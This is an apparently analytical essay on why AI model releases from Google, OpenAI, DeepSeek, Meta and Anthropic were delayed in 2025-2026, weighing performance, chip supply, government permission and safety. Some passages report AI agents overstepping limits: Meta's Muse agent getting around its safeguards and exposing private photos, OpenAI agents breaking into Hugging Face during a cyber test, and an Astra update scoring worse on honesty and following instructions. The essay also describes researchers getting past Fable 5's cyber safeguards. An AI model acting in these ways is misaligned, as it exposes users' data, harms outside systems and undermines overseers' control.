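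Seven weeks later, on 30 September, Google announced a larger model, Gemini 4 Argon, and a spokesperson confirmed that the company no longer planned to release 3.5 Pro. Khaleej Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, gives no official reason for the cancellation. The explanation still depends on Bloomberg's sources, though Google's decision to replace the model with a bigger one supports their account.

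Google kept releasing other models while 3.5 Pro was late. Fortune (2026) counted four Flash models in 106 days, so Google's safety reviews can't have stopped altogether. A Pro model could have raised risks that a Flash model didn't, but the reported problem was coding, which faster safety tests wouldn't have fixed. Safety may matter more to the timing of Argon. Google gave it first to selected cybersecurity partners and took part in the US government's voluntary pre-release access scheme.

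### Why weak models get cancelled

A model that arrives late also faces stronger competitors. Suppose a model scores four points below what its developer considers good enough to sell, and the engineers can improve it by two points a month. If the standard stays the same, they need two months. If better rival models raise the standard by 1.5 points a month, the engineers gain on it by only half a point a month and need eight. In general, the time to catch up is

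$$t = \frac{d}{m - g}$$

where *d* is the gap in points, *m* the model's monthly improvement and *g* the monthly rise in the standard. If *g* is as large as *m*, the model never becomes good enough, and the developer does better to put its effort into the next one.

These numbers are invented, but they help explain why a model delayed for weak performance may never be released. Gemini 3.5 Pro might have been an acceptable flagship in February 2026, when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. By September, Google was comparing its new model with OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Opus. Developers can also change their safety standards, as OpenAI and Anthropic have, but those standards don't rise automatically when a rival launches a better model.

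### How scarce chips limit a launch

OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, at first only for ChatGPT Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month. It had planned to give the $20 Plus tier access at the same time, according to TechSpot (2025). Sam Altman called the model "giant" and "expensive" and said OpenAI was "out of GPUs", the chips that most AI models run on. He expected to add tens of thousands of GPUs the following week and then open the model to Plus subscribers, according to *OpenAI has run out of GPUs, says Sam Altman* (Tom's Hardware, 2025).

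This is the clearest case of a chip shortage delaying wider access. OpenAI had already accepted the risk of selling the model, and its $20 customers would get the same one as its $200 customers, so no safety result could have shortened the extra week. Altman gave only the shortage as his reason, though a staggered release can also let a developer watch a small group for problems, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o's voice mode.

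The number of subscribers a company can serve depends on how fast its chips can produce text:

$$N = \frac{C \times k}{a \times r}$$

Here *C* is the number of chips available for the model, and *k* is the number of tokens (pieces of words) each chip produces per second. *a* is the share of subscribers waiting for an answer at the busiest time of day, and *r* is the number of tokens each of them receives per second.

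Suppose a company has 20,000 chips that each produce 500 tokens a second. If 2% of subscribers are waiting for an answer at the peak and each receives 50 tokens a second, the company can serve 10 million subscribers. A much larger model might produce only 100 tokens a second on each chip. The same chips could serve 2 million subscribers, and the company would need another 80,000 chips to serve all 10 million. Reasoning models also raise the share of subscribers waiting at the peak, because each answer takes longer.

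A company that doesn't have the extra chips can still launch if it reduces demand:

- It can charge more. OpenAI charged developers $75 per million tokens that they sent to GPT-4.5 and $150 per million that the model wrote. Slashdot's *OpenAI Sam Altman Says the Company Is 'Out of GPUs'*, which reprints TechCrunch's report, puts the first price at 30 times that of GPT-4o. The price also had to cover the cost of running a very large model, so it wasn't purely a way to ration chips.
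- It can limit how much each customer uses the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 in March 2023. If a cap halves the share of people waiting at the peak, the chips in the example can serve 4 million subscribers instead of 2 million.
- It can admit only some customers, as OpenAI did with the Pro tier.

A chip shortage usually delays a model's general availability rather than its first release, which is why some people suspected a shortage when Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos in 2026.

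The company can also move chips from training to serving customers, though this can slow its work on better models. A developer that says it has run out of chips has usually decided how many to keep for its next model, so when it can serve a new model depends partly on its own priorities.

Google may have had this problem with 3.5 Pro. The Wall Street Journal's sources said that Pro models take more computing power to modify than Flash models, for which several teams can try different approaches at once. Google had meanwhile made 3.5 Flash the default in its Gemini app and in AI Mode in Search worldwide (Google, *Gemini 3.5*). Its developer services went from processing 16 billion tokens a minute to about 22 billion in one quarter. Fortune reports that Google described its computing supply as constrained. If customer demand left less computing power for experiments on 3.5 Pro, a chip shortage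 contributed to what looked from outside like only a performance problem, though the Journal's sources didn't claim that a shortage played a part.

### GPT-5, delayed for three reasons

On 4 April 2025 Altman announced in a post that OpenAI would release two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, within weeks and GPT-5 "in a few months". He gave three reasons for waiting, none of which concerned safety. OpenAI could make GPT-5 much better than it had first thought, it was finding it hard to "smoothly integrate everything", and it wanted enough capacity for "unprecedented demand" (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI delaying GPT-5 launch 'for a few months'*, 2025).

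The worry about capacity was credible at the time. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5 is on hold as OpenAI changes plans* (2025) connects it with recent outages, which came after millions of new users signed up to try ChatGPT's image generator. The image generator was using chips that GPT-5 would need.

There is also some evidence of the integration problem. The Decoder notes that OpenAI had meant to include o3 in GPT-5 instead of selling it separately. By April it could offer o3 to customers within weeks, so the reasoning ability existed, but OpenAI hadn't yet combined it with everything else in one system. Altman's first reason is harder to assess, because a company can make the same announcement whether it has found an exciting improvement or has a model that would disappoint people.

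OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, about four months after the post. It hasn't said which of the three jobs took longest. METR had three weeks with the model before launch, so if its tests were the last step before release, cutting them to one week would have saved two weeks. Other safety work may have taken longer. Nothing in Altman's explanation suggests that safety caused the delay he announced in April. By July, OpenAI had already applied safeguards for high biological risk to ChatGPT agent.

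### DeepSeek's failed training runs

Chip problems can also arise much earlier, while a model is being trained. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released the reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and then began work on its successor, R2. That August, Olcott and Wu (2025) reported in the Financial Times article *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei’s chips* that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Ascend chips from the Chinese company Huawei instead of American ones from Nvidia. Three people familiar with the matter said DeepSeek had persistent technical problems when it tried to train R2 on the Ascend chips.

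DeepSeek couldn't complete a successful training run on Huawei's chips, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the model. Training is harder because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly for weeks, and a fault in a few of them can interrupt the whole run. Answering a user's question takes far fewer chips and can be repeated if it fails.

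*DeepSeek delays new AI model amid Huawei chip issues* (2025) cites sources who called the chip problems the main reason that DeepSeek's R2 missed its planned launch in May. KrASIA's *DeepSeek delays R2 launch over chip woes* (2025) mentions slow data labelling as another cause. DeepSeek never released R2.

R2 hadn't finished training by May, so no safety result could have made a launch possible that month. Government policy may have had more influence on the date. If officials did push DeepSeek towards Huawei's chips, they helped delay the model without having to approve or refuse its release.

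### Muse

Meta said publicly that safety had delayed a product called Muse, but it has used that name for two products. Muse Spark is a language model that Meta released on 8 April 2026. Muse, which staff knew as Hatch, is a personal agent that can send emails, make payments and book travel through a person's own accounts. Meta launched it in the United States on 8 September.

On 15 September Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, posted that the company had "delayed shipping Muse for several months to focus on safety and security." ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) reproduces the post but describes Muse as an advanced AI model. Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar* (2026) correctly identifies it as the agent. The earlier press reports of weak performance were about a model, not the agent.

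In March the New York Times had reported that Meta was postponing a model code-named Avocado from that month to at least May. In internal tests, it had performed worse than the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at reasoning, programming and writing, according to The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado*. The newspaper's sources placed its performance between that of Google's Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3.0. A source told Reuters the same, according to *Meta pushes AI model ‘Avocado’ rollout to May or later, NYT reports* (2026). Meta's AI leaders had discussed temporarily licensing Gemini.

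Muse Spark came out less than four weeks after that report. Peers seems to assume in *Meta Tries to Light a Fire in AI Market* that it was Avocado. If so, Meta released Avocado earlier than the sources had predicted. Either way, the reported reason for Avocado's delay was performance, and Zuckerberg's statement doesn't contradict that because he was talking about a different product.

The evidence that safety concerns delayed the agent is fairly good. Vishal Shah, Meta's vice-president of AI products, said at the launch that Meta had first delayed Muse in April to make it more secure. He said this four days before Amodei called on the industry to slow down, so Meta didn't invent the explanation for that debate. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes running each person's agent on a separate secure computer with its own browser. An agent that can read someone's email and spend their money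 would also be hard to sell without that kind of protection.

But Shah's account covered more than safety. According to *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Meta decided that Muse had met its minimum requirements for safety, security, privacy, model performance and other measures. In May, Meta was still training the agent and aimed to finish internal tests by the end of June, if Claw Times correctly relays an earlier report by The Information. On 2 September, six days before the launch, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3, an update with better coding and agentic skills. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, told Axios that the usability improvements would help with products such as personal agents (*Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues*, 2026).

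A faster security fix could therefore have brought this launch forward. If the agent needed Spark 1.3, Meta couldn't have launched the agent before 2 September, so a faster fix would have saved at most six days. If an earlier version of Spark was good enough, it might have saved months. Meta hasn't said which version it considered good enough.

Meta's safety standard can't have been very strict, either. In the week of the launch, employees were still reporting serious failures in internal posts that Reuters saw. Muse had uploaded sensitive information without permission, and in one test it got around its safeguards and exposed a person's private photos. It was also unreliable at ordinary tasks. When one employee asked it to watch for tickets that sell out quickly, it stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes. Shah said no one could promise there would never be a mistake. Meta evidently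 decided the remaining faults were acceptable, so the release date depended on its judgment as well as on the repairs.

Zuckerberg also had a reason to tell the story, because he was arguing that each company could pace itself. He wrote of the delay that Meta "didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would." In the same post he said that Meta had committed most of its computing power to serving people instead of racing towards AI that improves itself, and he called this one of the best ways to develop the technology safely. A company with billions of users would also want to do this for commercial reasons.

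### Companies announce safety delays and leave weak models to leaks

The explanations for these delays came from very different sources:

| Delay | Reason | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Behemoth, 2025 | Too little improvement | Unnamed sources, to the Wall Street Journal |
| DeepSeek R2, 2025 | Failed training on Huawei chips | Unnamed sources, to the Financial Times |
| Avocado, 2026 | Weaker than rival models | Unnamed sources, to the New York Times |
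| Gemini 3.5 Pro, 2026 | Weak coding | Unnamed sources, to Bloomberg |
| GPT-4.5 for Plus subscribers, 2025 | Not enough chips | Altman |
| GPT-5, 2025 | A better model, integration, capacity | Altman |
| gpt-oss, July 2025 | More safety tests | Altman |
| Muse agent, 2026 | Safety and security | Shah and Zuckerberg |

In this small group, executives announced both safety delays, but the public learned about the weak models through leaks. This is because a safety delay makes a company look responsible, while a weak model worries investors and helps competitors recruit. Meta's shares fell 2% on the day of the Behemoth report. When executives do announce a delay that involves capability, they can present it as good news, as Altman did with GPT-5 and the first gpt-oss delay. A chip shortage isn't very embarrassing either, because it suggests the product is popular. Altman introduced his admission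 about GPT-4.5 by saying OpenAI had been "growing a lot".

Counting the publicly stated reasons would therefore exaggerate the role of safety. Suppose developers delay twelve models in a year, nine because of weak performance and three for safety. If the public learns the reason for all three safety delays but only a third of the others, the record will contain three of each. More generally, the ratio in the public record is

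$$\frac{\text{safety delays reported}}{\text{performance delays reported}} = \frac{S}{P} \times \frac{p_S}{p_P}$$

where *S* and *P* are the true numbers and $p_S$ and $p_P$ are the shares that become public with their reasons. In the example the true ratio is one to three, and the public record makes it look like one to one. Nobody seems to have measured the two shares for real models, so the correct adjustment is unknown. When a delay has two causes, a company can also name only the more flattering one, which turns a mixed case into a safety case.

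Some omissions instead make safety concerns look less influential than they were. A company may keep quiet about a dangerous flaw because it fears lawsuits, or fix the flaw before it has told anyone about a launch date. Safety staff who talk to reporters also tend to complain about launches that went ahead too fast, as they did with GPT-4o. Press leaks can therefore understate the influence of safety concerns on release dates, though company announcements can overstate it.

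Delays are hardest to see when nobody outside the company knew the planned date. Meta had never publicly committed to a date for Behemoth, so without the leak it wouldn't have had to explain anything. By contrast, Pichai had promised a June release, so it was obvious when Google missed it. When Google announced Argon, it gave no date for a public release.

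## Claude Mythos, 2026: four months of limited access

Anthropic also announced a model in 2026 without a date for general release, but explained why. On 7 April it said that Claude Mythos Preview was so good at hacking that it would offer the model only to selected organisations, for defending software. Nine weeks later it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a newer model of the same class with stronger safeguards.

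Dario Amodei describes the wait as an expensive safety decision. Anthropic may instead have lacked the chips to serve such a large model, or limited access may have suited it commercially. Three days after the launch, the United States government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, so the case also involves government permission.

### From internal use to general sale

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
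| 24 February | Anthropic's staff start using an early version of Mythos Preview |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces access for selected organisations |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The US government restricts both models, and Anthropic suspends them for everyone |
| 26 June | The government allows Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
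| 30 June | The government lifts the restrictions |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

Early signs during training suggested that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. Anthropic wrote in its system card that it therefore held a 24-hour alignment review, its first of this kind, before letting staff use the model widely. The review was meant to check that the model wouldn't damage the company's own systems.

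The April programme, described in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), gave access to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Many of the partners had already used the model for several weeks. Their terms of use restricted them to cybersecurity work.

Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale. In the June system card, Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of a "new large language model". Fable 5 is the public version and has extra safeguards, some of which are lifted in Mythos 5 for trusted partners.

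### What the model could do

Mythos Preview could find flaws in software and write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break in, with almost no human help. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

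In a later update, Anthropic reported scanning more than 1,000 open-source projects and finding 6,202 flaws that the model estimated to be of high or critical severity.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, independently evaluated the model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes it as a step up from earlier models. AISI's hardest tests are cyber ranges, simulated networks for the model to attack. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network that takes 32 steps to capture, which AISI estimates would take human experts about 20 hours.

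| Model | "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, version tested in April | 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, version tested in May | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |

No model had completed "The Last Ones" before the April test. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. But the test networks had no security staff or monitoring, so the results don't show that the model could compromise a well-defended network.

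AISI attributed the better results in May to a newer version of the same model, which The Decoder reports Anthropic also gave to its partners. The improvement on "The Last Ones" could be luck. If two equally good models each succeeded about half the time, their number of successes in ten attempts would differ by three or more roughly a quarter of the time. The completions of "Cooling Tower" are better evidence that Anthropic was still improving the model during the hold.

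OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 to the public in April, and it did as well on "The Last Ones" as the first version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) relays the sceptics' point that the two models performed equally well on a range of cyber benchmarks. If so, the hold gave defenders a shorter head start over attackers than Anthropic had hoped. But Anthropic couldn't have counted on a rival model matching its own so soon when it saw what Mythos Preview could do in February. The programmer Simon Willison, who wasn't one of the trusted partners, found the risks credible and thought extra time for defenders was a reasonable trade-off.

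Anthropic's written safety policy didn't require the hold, as the company said in a footnote to the April system card. Anthropic also judged that the risk of catastrophe from new chemical or biological weapons would have stayed low even with a general release. The policy had required safeguards to be finished before Claude Opus 4 launched, but holding back Mythos Preview was management's choice, which it could have reversed without violating the policy.

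### The safeguards Anthropic built by June

In April, Anthropic said it needed to make progress on safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs before it could offer Mythos-class models widely. It planned to try the safeguards first on an upcoming Opus model that posed less risk. The hold depended on a condition, but "progress" is vague, and the announcement set no numerical target for the safeguards.

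Blocking cyberattacks is harder than blocking help with biological weapons, because programmers ask about security flaws every day and programming is a large part of what customers use Claude for. Anthropic sorts these requests into four groups:

| Group | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, testing a client's network by breaking into it | Block until Anthropic can identify legitimate users |
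| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, block a large share |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches | Allow, apart from mistakes |

A classifier can't perfectly separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic set its classifier to block some requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through. The company calls this a safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

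Anthropic also made the classifiers' mistakes less disruptive for users. When a classifier flags a request, Fable 5 passes it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, so the user usually still gets an answer. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) lists cyber, biology, chemistry and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers) among the subjects affected. Fortune (2026) reported that in Anthropic's early data, at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5. The other sessions could still include a lot of legitimate work.

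In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own teams then spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak for cyber tasks.

The reassignment is some of the best evidence that safety was holding up the release. If Anthropic had been waiting for chips, the extra staff would have finished the safeguards earlier without bringing the release forward. Dianne Penn, who runs product management for Anthropic's research, told Fortune that the company knew it would block some harmless requests at first but wanted to release the model "as soon as we could". By her account, Anthropic released the model once the safeguards were strong enough, without waiting until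 they blocked fewer harmless requests.

Both facts are also consistent with Anthropic having already chosen a launch date. A company with a June deadline would add staff in May and accept clumsy filters. If so, Anthropic first made the release depend on a safety condition, but later set a date that the safeguards team had to meet.

### Amodei's account

On 21 October 2026 Amodei defended Anthropic's record in a long post on X. According to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026), he was answering Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised Anthropic after a bill it had drafted leaked. Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the post.

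Amodei wrote that Anthropic had its first models of this class in February but held back general release until June, when its cyber safeguards were stronger. He wrote that releasing the model to everyone would have been "much more economically rational" and that by waiting Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He said many companies used the time to secure their systems before models with such cyber skills became widely available.

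The claim that the hold was expensive is believable. Anthropic considered the model well ahead of anything on sale, but refused to sell it for ordinary work until nine weeks after announcing it. Anthropic still kept at least some of its lead. In June it reported higher scores than OpenAI's and Google's models on every benchmark, according to Axios.

Amodei was also defending the company against criticism, five days before it published its prospectus for investors. Mowshowitz, who praises him for replying, thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic's decisions in several of the cases on Amodei's list, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see. He doesn't say which cases, so his remark isn't evidence of a chip shortage, though it is a reason to examine the other explanations.

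### Did Anthropic have enough chips?

Prices are the best evidence for the chip-shortage explanation. Once their free credits ran out, partners were to pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview. Two months later, Anthropic charged $10 and $50 for Fable 5. If prices were proportional to the computing used, Fable 5 needed 60% less computing per token, and the same chips could process two and a half times as many tokens. In that case, Anthropic may have been waiting for a Mythos-class model that it had enough chips to offer widely. But it could also have set a high price for a small programme because partners would pay it.

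Anthropic rationed Fable 5 too. WaveSpeed's *Claude Fable 5 Just Shipped* (2026), a vendor's blog post, reports that some subscribers could use it at no extra charge only until 22 June and then had to buy credits. When the model returned in July, Anthropic let most subscribers use up to half their weekly allowance on it for one week, then sold them credits. Computing power was probably still scarce after the launch and may have been scarcer in April.

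The partner programme was too small to show whether Anthropic had enough computing power for a public release. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, which at April prices would buy at most 4 trillion tokens, and only if the model wrote nothing back. Google's developer services were processing about that much every three hours in 2026. Anthropic could therefore have supplied its partners comfortably and still been unable to serve the public. Calvin counts deals for $500 billion in computing power among Anthropic's activities. These deals indicate that the company wanted far more computing power than it had, but not how much it could have spared for Mythos Preview in April.

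A chip shortage alone doesn't explain what Anthropic did. OpenAI was out of chips when it launched GPT-4.5, and it sold the model at a high price to its highest-paying subscribers. Anthropic could have done the same at $25 and $125. Instead it gave away credits and allowed its partners to use the model only for cybersecurity. Those terms make more sense for a company worried about misuse than for one trying to get the most money from scarce chips.

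In June, Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public but kept Mythos 5 for trusted partners, with no clear timeline for admitting more. The two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. They also have the same price, so a customer using either should need about the same number of chips. Restricting only Mythos 5 is therefore strong evidence that Anthropic really was worried about misuse, although it doesn't prove that the safeguards were finished after the chips became available.

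A shortage would also weaken Amodei's claim about money. If all of Anthropic's chips were busy, it could serve more Mythos customers only by serving fewer customers of its other models. The switch would raise revenue only if

$$p_M \times k_M > p_O \times k_O$$

where *p* is the price per token, *k* is the number of tokens a chip produces in an hour, *M* stands for Mythos Preview and *O* for Opus. Mythos Preview's price was five times that of Opus 4.8. Selling it instead of Opus would therefore have brought in more money per chip as long as it needed less than five times as much computing per token. It might also have attracted customers from rivals. Amodei's claim is plausible on these numbers, but it depends on a computing cost that he didn't give.

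### Did limited access suit Anthropic?

Anthropic was already getting some value from using Mythos Preview internally. Limited access also made it harder for competitors to train their own models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. Fable 5 launched with safeguards against this, so Anthropic may have waited for them partly to protect its technology. Amodei wrote in October that distillation generally isn't a major commercial threat to Anthropic, although he considers it a security problem.

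The publicity was also useful, because calling a model too powerful for general release advertises it. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). According to Tech Trenches, the company filed confidentially for a share listing on 1 June, eight days before Fable 5 came out. Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic's safety announcements keep falling close to launches and financing events, but concedes that it can't prove anyone timed them. Anthropic raised money and released models so often in 2026 that many such coincidences would have occurred anyway.

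These benefits mean Anthropic gave up less during the hold than it seems, but they probably don't explain the hold. Anthropic could have got most of the publicity by announcing the model and selling it a week later, and staff could have kept using it after a public launch. The commercial argument better explains why the hold ended. Once OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5, each further week lost Anthropic customers and protected the public less, so Anthropic had a growing reason to accept imperfect filters in June.

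### An upper bound on the safety delay

Amodei's four months run from February to June, but the version that staff received on February 24 was an early one. Anthropic still had to improve it, test it and prepare it for customers, and it would have had to do some of that work even if it had no concern about hacking.

Anthropic released Fable 5 three and a half months (105 days) after the first internal use. Better cyber safeguards could have saved at most that much time, and only if Anthropic had been able to sell the model as soon as its staff could use it, which is very unlikely.

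A more realistic starting point is 7 April, 63 days before the release. By then outside companies had used Mythos Preview for real work, and Anthropic had published its test results and was preparing to sell access through its own platform and three cloud services. The model and most of the product were ready. If Anthropic also had enough chips by then, general release could have come about nine weeks earlier with finished safeguards. If it had enough chips only from 20 May, the release could have come 20 days earlier.

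Safety work may also have delayed the April announcement, in which case 63 days is too low. Anthropic spent some of the preceding weeks finding flaws and reporting them to the people who could fix them. But it was also finishing the model, and it hasn't said how much time each took.

Anthropic doubled the safeguards team only in the month before the launch, which suggests that other work was also unfinished in April. If the safeguards alone had kept its best model off the market since early April, Anthropic would have had a strong commercial reason to move those people sooner. It may have underestimated the job, or it may have been in less of a hurry because the new model or the chips weren't ready either.

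Safety is still the most likely reason Anthropic kept its Mythos-class models off general sale in April and May. The restrictions limited what customers could do with the model, and Anthropic lifted them for the public only after building filters for the dangerous uses. The length of the delay is much less certain than the reason for it.

### The government takes Fable 5 off the market

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order under export control law, which regulates the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even those in the United States or employed by Anthropic. The company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

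The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners, had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Officials feared that hostile users could do the same.

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. In its tests, weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and every model, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It argued that the researchers had got through the safety margin to some routine defensive work, but not to the abilities that made Mythos dangerous. It added that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases.

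That defence is reasonable if the tests were fair, but Anthropic ran them itself and had a lot of money at stake. The government's position is harder to assess because its letter didn't explain the security concern in detail. Relations between Anthropic and the government were also poor. Bove notes that the Department of Defense had earlier labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. He also cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted the administration's requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

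The restrictions lasted 18 days, and customers got Fable 5 back on the 19th. In that time, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless programming requests. Anthropic also made commitments to the government, and The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after the company agreed to them.

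Building the classifier may have taken only a small part of the 18 days. A year earlier, Anthropic had estimated that it could train a classifier against a new attack in under an hour and deploy it within days. Testing this one with the government would have taken longer, and the two sides also had to negotiate the commitments. A faster technical fix might therefore have brought Fable 5 back only slightly sooner.

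Government permission also depended on who would use the model. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", according to a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). Bove reports that these partners included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards but stayed blocked for four more days. If the government had considered only what each model would refuse to do, it would have cleared Fable 5 first.

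Government permission was therefore a separate requirement from safety. Anthropic had judged Fable 5 safe enough to sell by 9 June, after tests in which the US government took part. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extremely strong. Neither judgment gave the company permission to keep selling the model. Permission also differs from the other requirements because a government can withdraw it after launch, as the US government did within three days.

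If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, it could have kept Fable 5 available to American customers under the order while it negotiated. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers to consider whether they need such checks. Identity checks could shorten a suspension for most of a company's home market, though they wouldn't make a model less dangerous.

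Anthropic's commitments could affect the timing of its later launches. It promised to give the government expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. Its statement sets no fixed number of days for those tests. The tests may not delay a launch if they run alongside Anthropic's own. But if officials can't start until the model and its safeguards are finished, their testing will add time after the safety work, which Anthropic can make up only by finishing its own work sooner.

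## GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026: one limited, one cancelled

In June 2026 the US government took Fable 5 off the market against Anthropic's wishes. Later that year OpenAI chose to hold back two of its models. It released GPT-6 Astra in September with the most advanced hacking abilities blocked for ordinary customers. Later that month it cancelled an update, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than GPT-6 Astra on tests of honesty and staying within its instructions.

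OpenAI designed both models to work as agents, which can take on a whole job, plan it and carry it out using software tools with little supervision. An agent that does things nobody asked for can endanger outsiders and annoy the customer, so it's hard to say whether concerns about safety or product quality stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Two pauses before the launch

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI said Astra wasn't involved, but it then paused some of Astra's training while it secured the computers it uses to train models.

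| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| Between the break-in and 18 August | OpenAI pauses some training of its newest models for two weeks |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that Astra may be Critical in cybersecurity and pauses work on it that falls short of new security rules |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest training run |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical; Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1 |
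| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra to selected organisations, with paying subscribers to follow within days |

Only some of the paused work could have delayed Astra's launch. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the two-week pause, which covered reinforcement learning for models the company intended to release. Some of Astra's training stopped during the pause. The largest run stayed on hold until 28 August, but OpenAI intended it for future versions of Astra, so the September release didn't depend on it.

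The pause of 7 August applied to any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter rules on isolation, network access and monitoring. Eleven days later, a significant number of the paused jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, which would have kept the wait for safety tests short. It wrote that the new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development for safety reasons.

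### The Critical rating

OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and write working exploits for them. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws, where GPT-5.6 had scored 78.5%. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two unreported flaws. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a single file. It also combined several flaws in a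 well-protected operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating, as it wrote the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It acted without waiting for a firm result, much as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4, and didn't confirm the rating until 1 September.

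OpenAI's written policy required stronger safeguards for a Critical model, whereas Anthropic had held back Mythos Preview without any such rule. The policy didn't set a number of days or a passing score for the safeguards. They had to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, in OpenAI's judgment.

### What OpenAI did before releasing Astra

OpenAI had to guard against two dangers: hostile customers could use Astra to attack well-protected systems, or Astra could do so without anyone asking.

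To guard against hostile customers, OpenAI trained the model to refuse more reliably. When testers used jailbreaks to ask for forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also had classifiers to catch some of the requests that the model didn't refuse. It set stricter limits for accounts that looked risky and extended its monitoring of them to spot attacks spread over several conversations.

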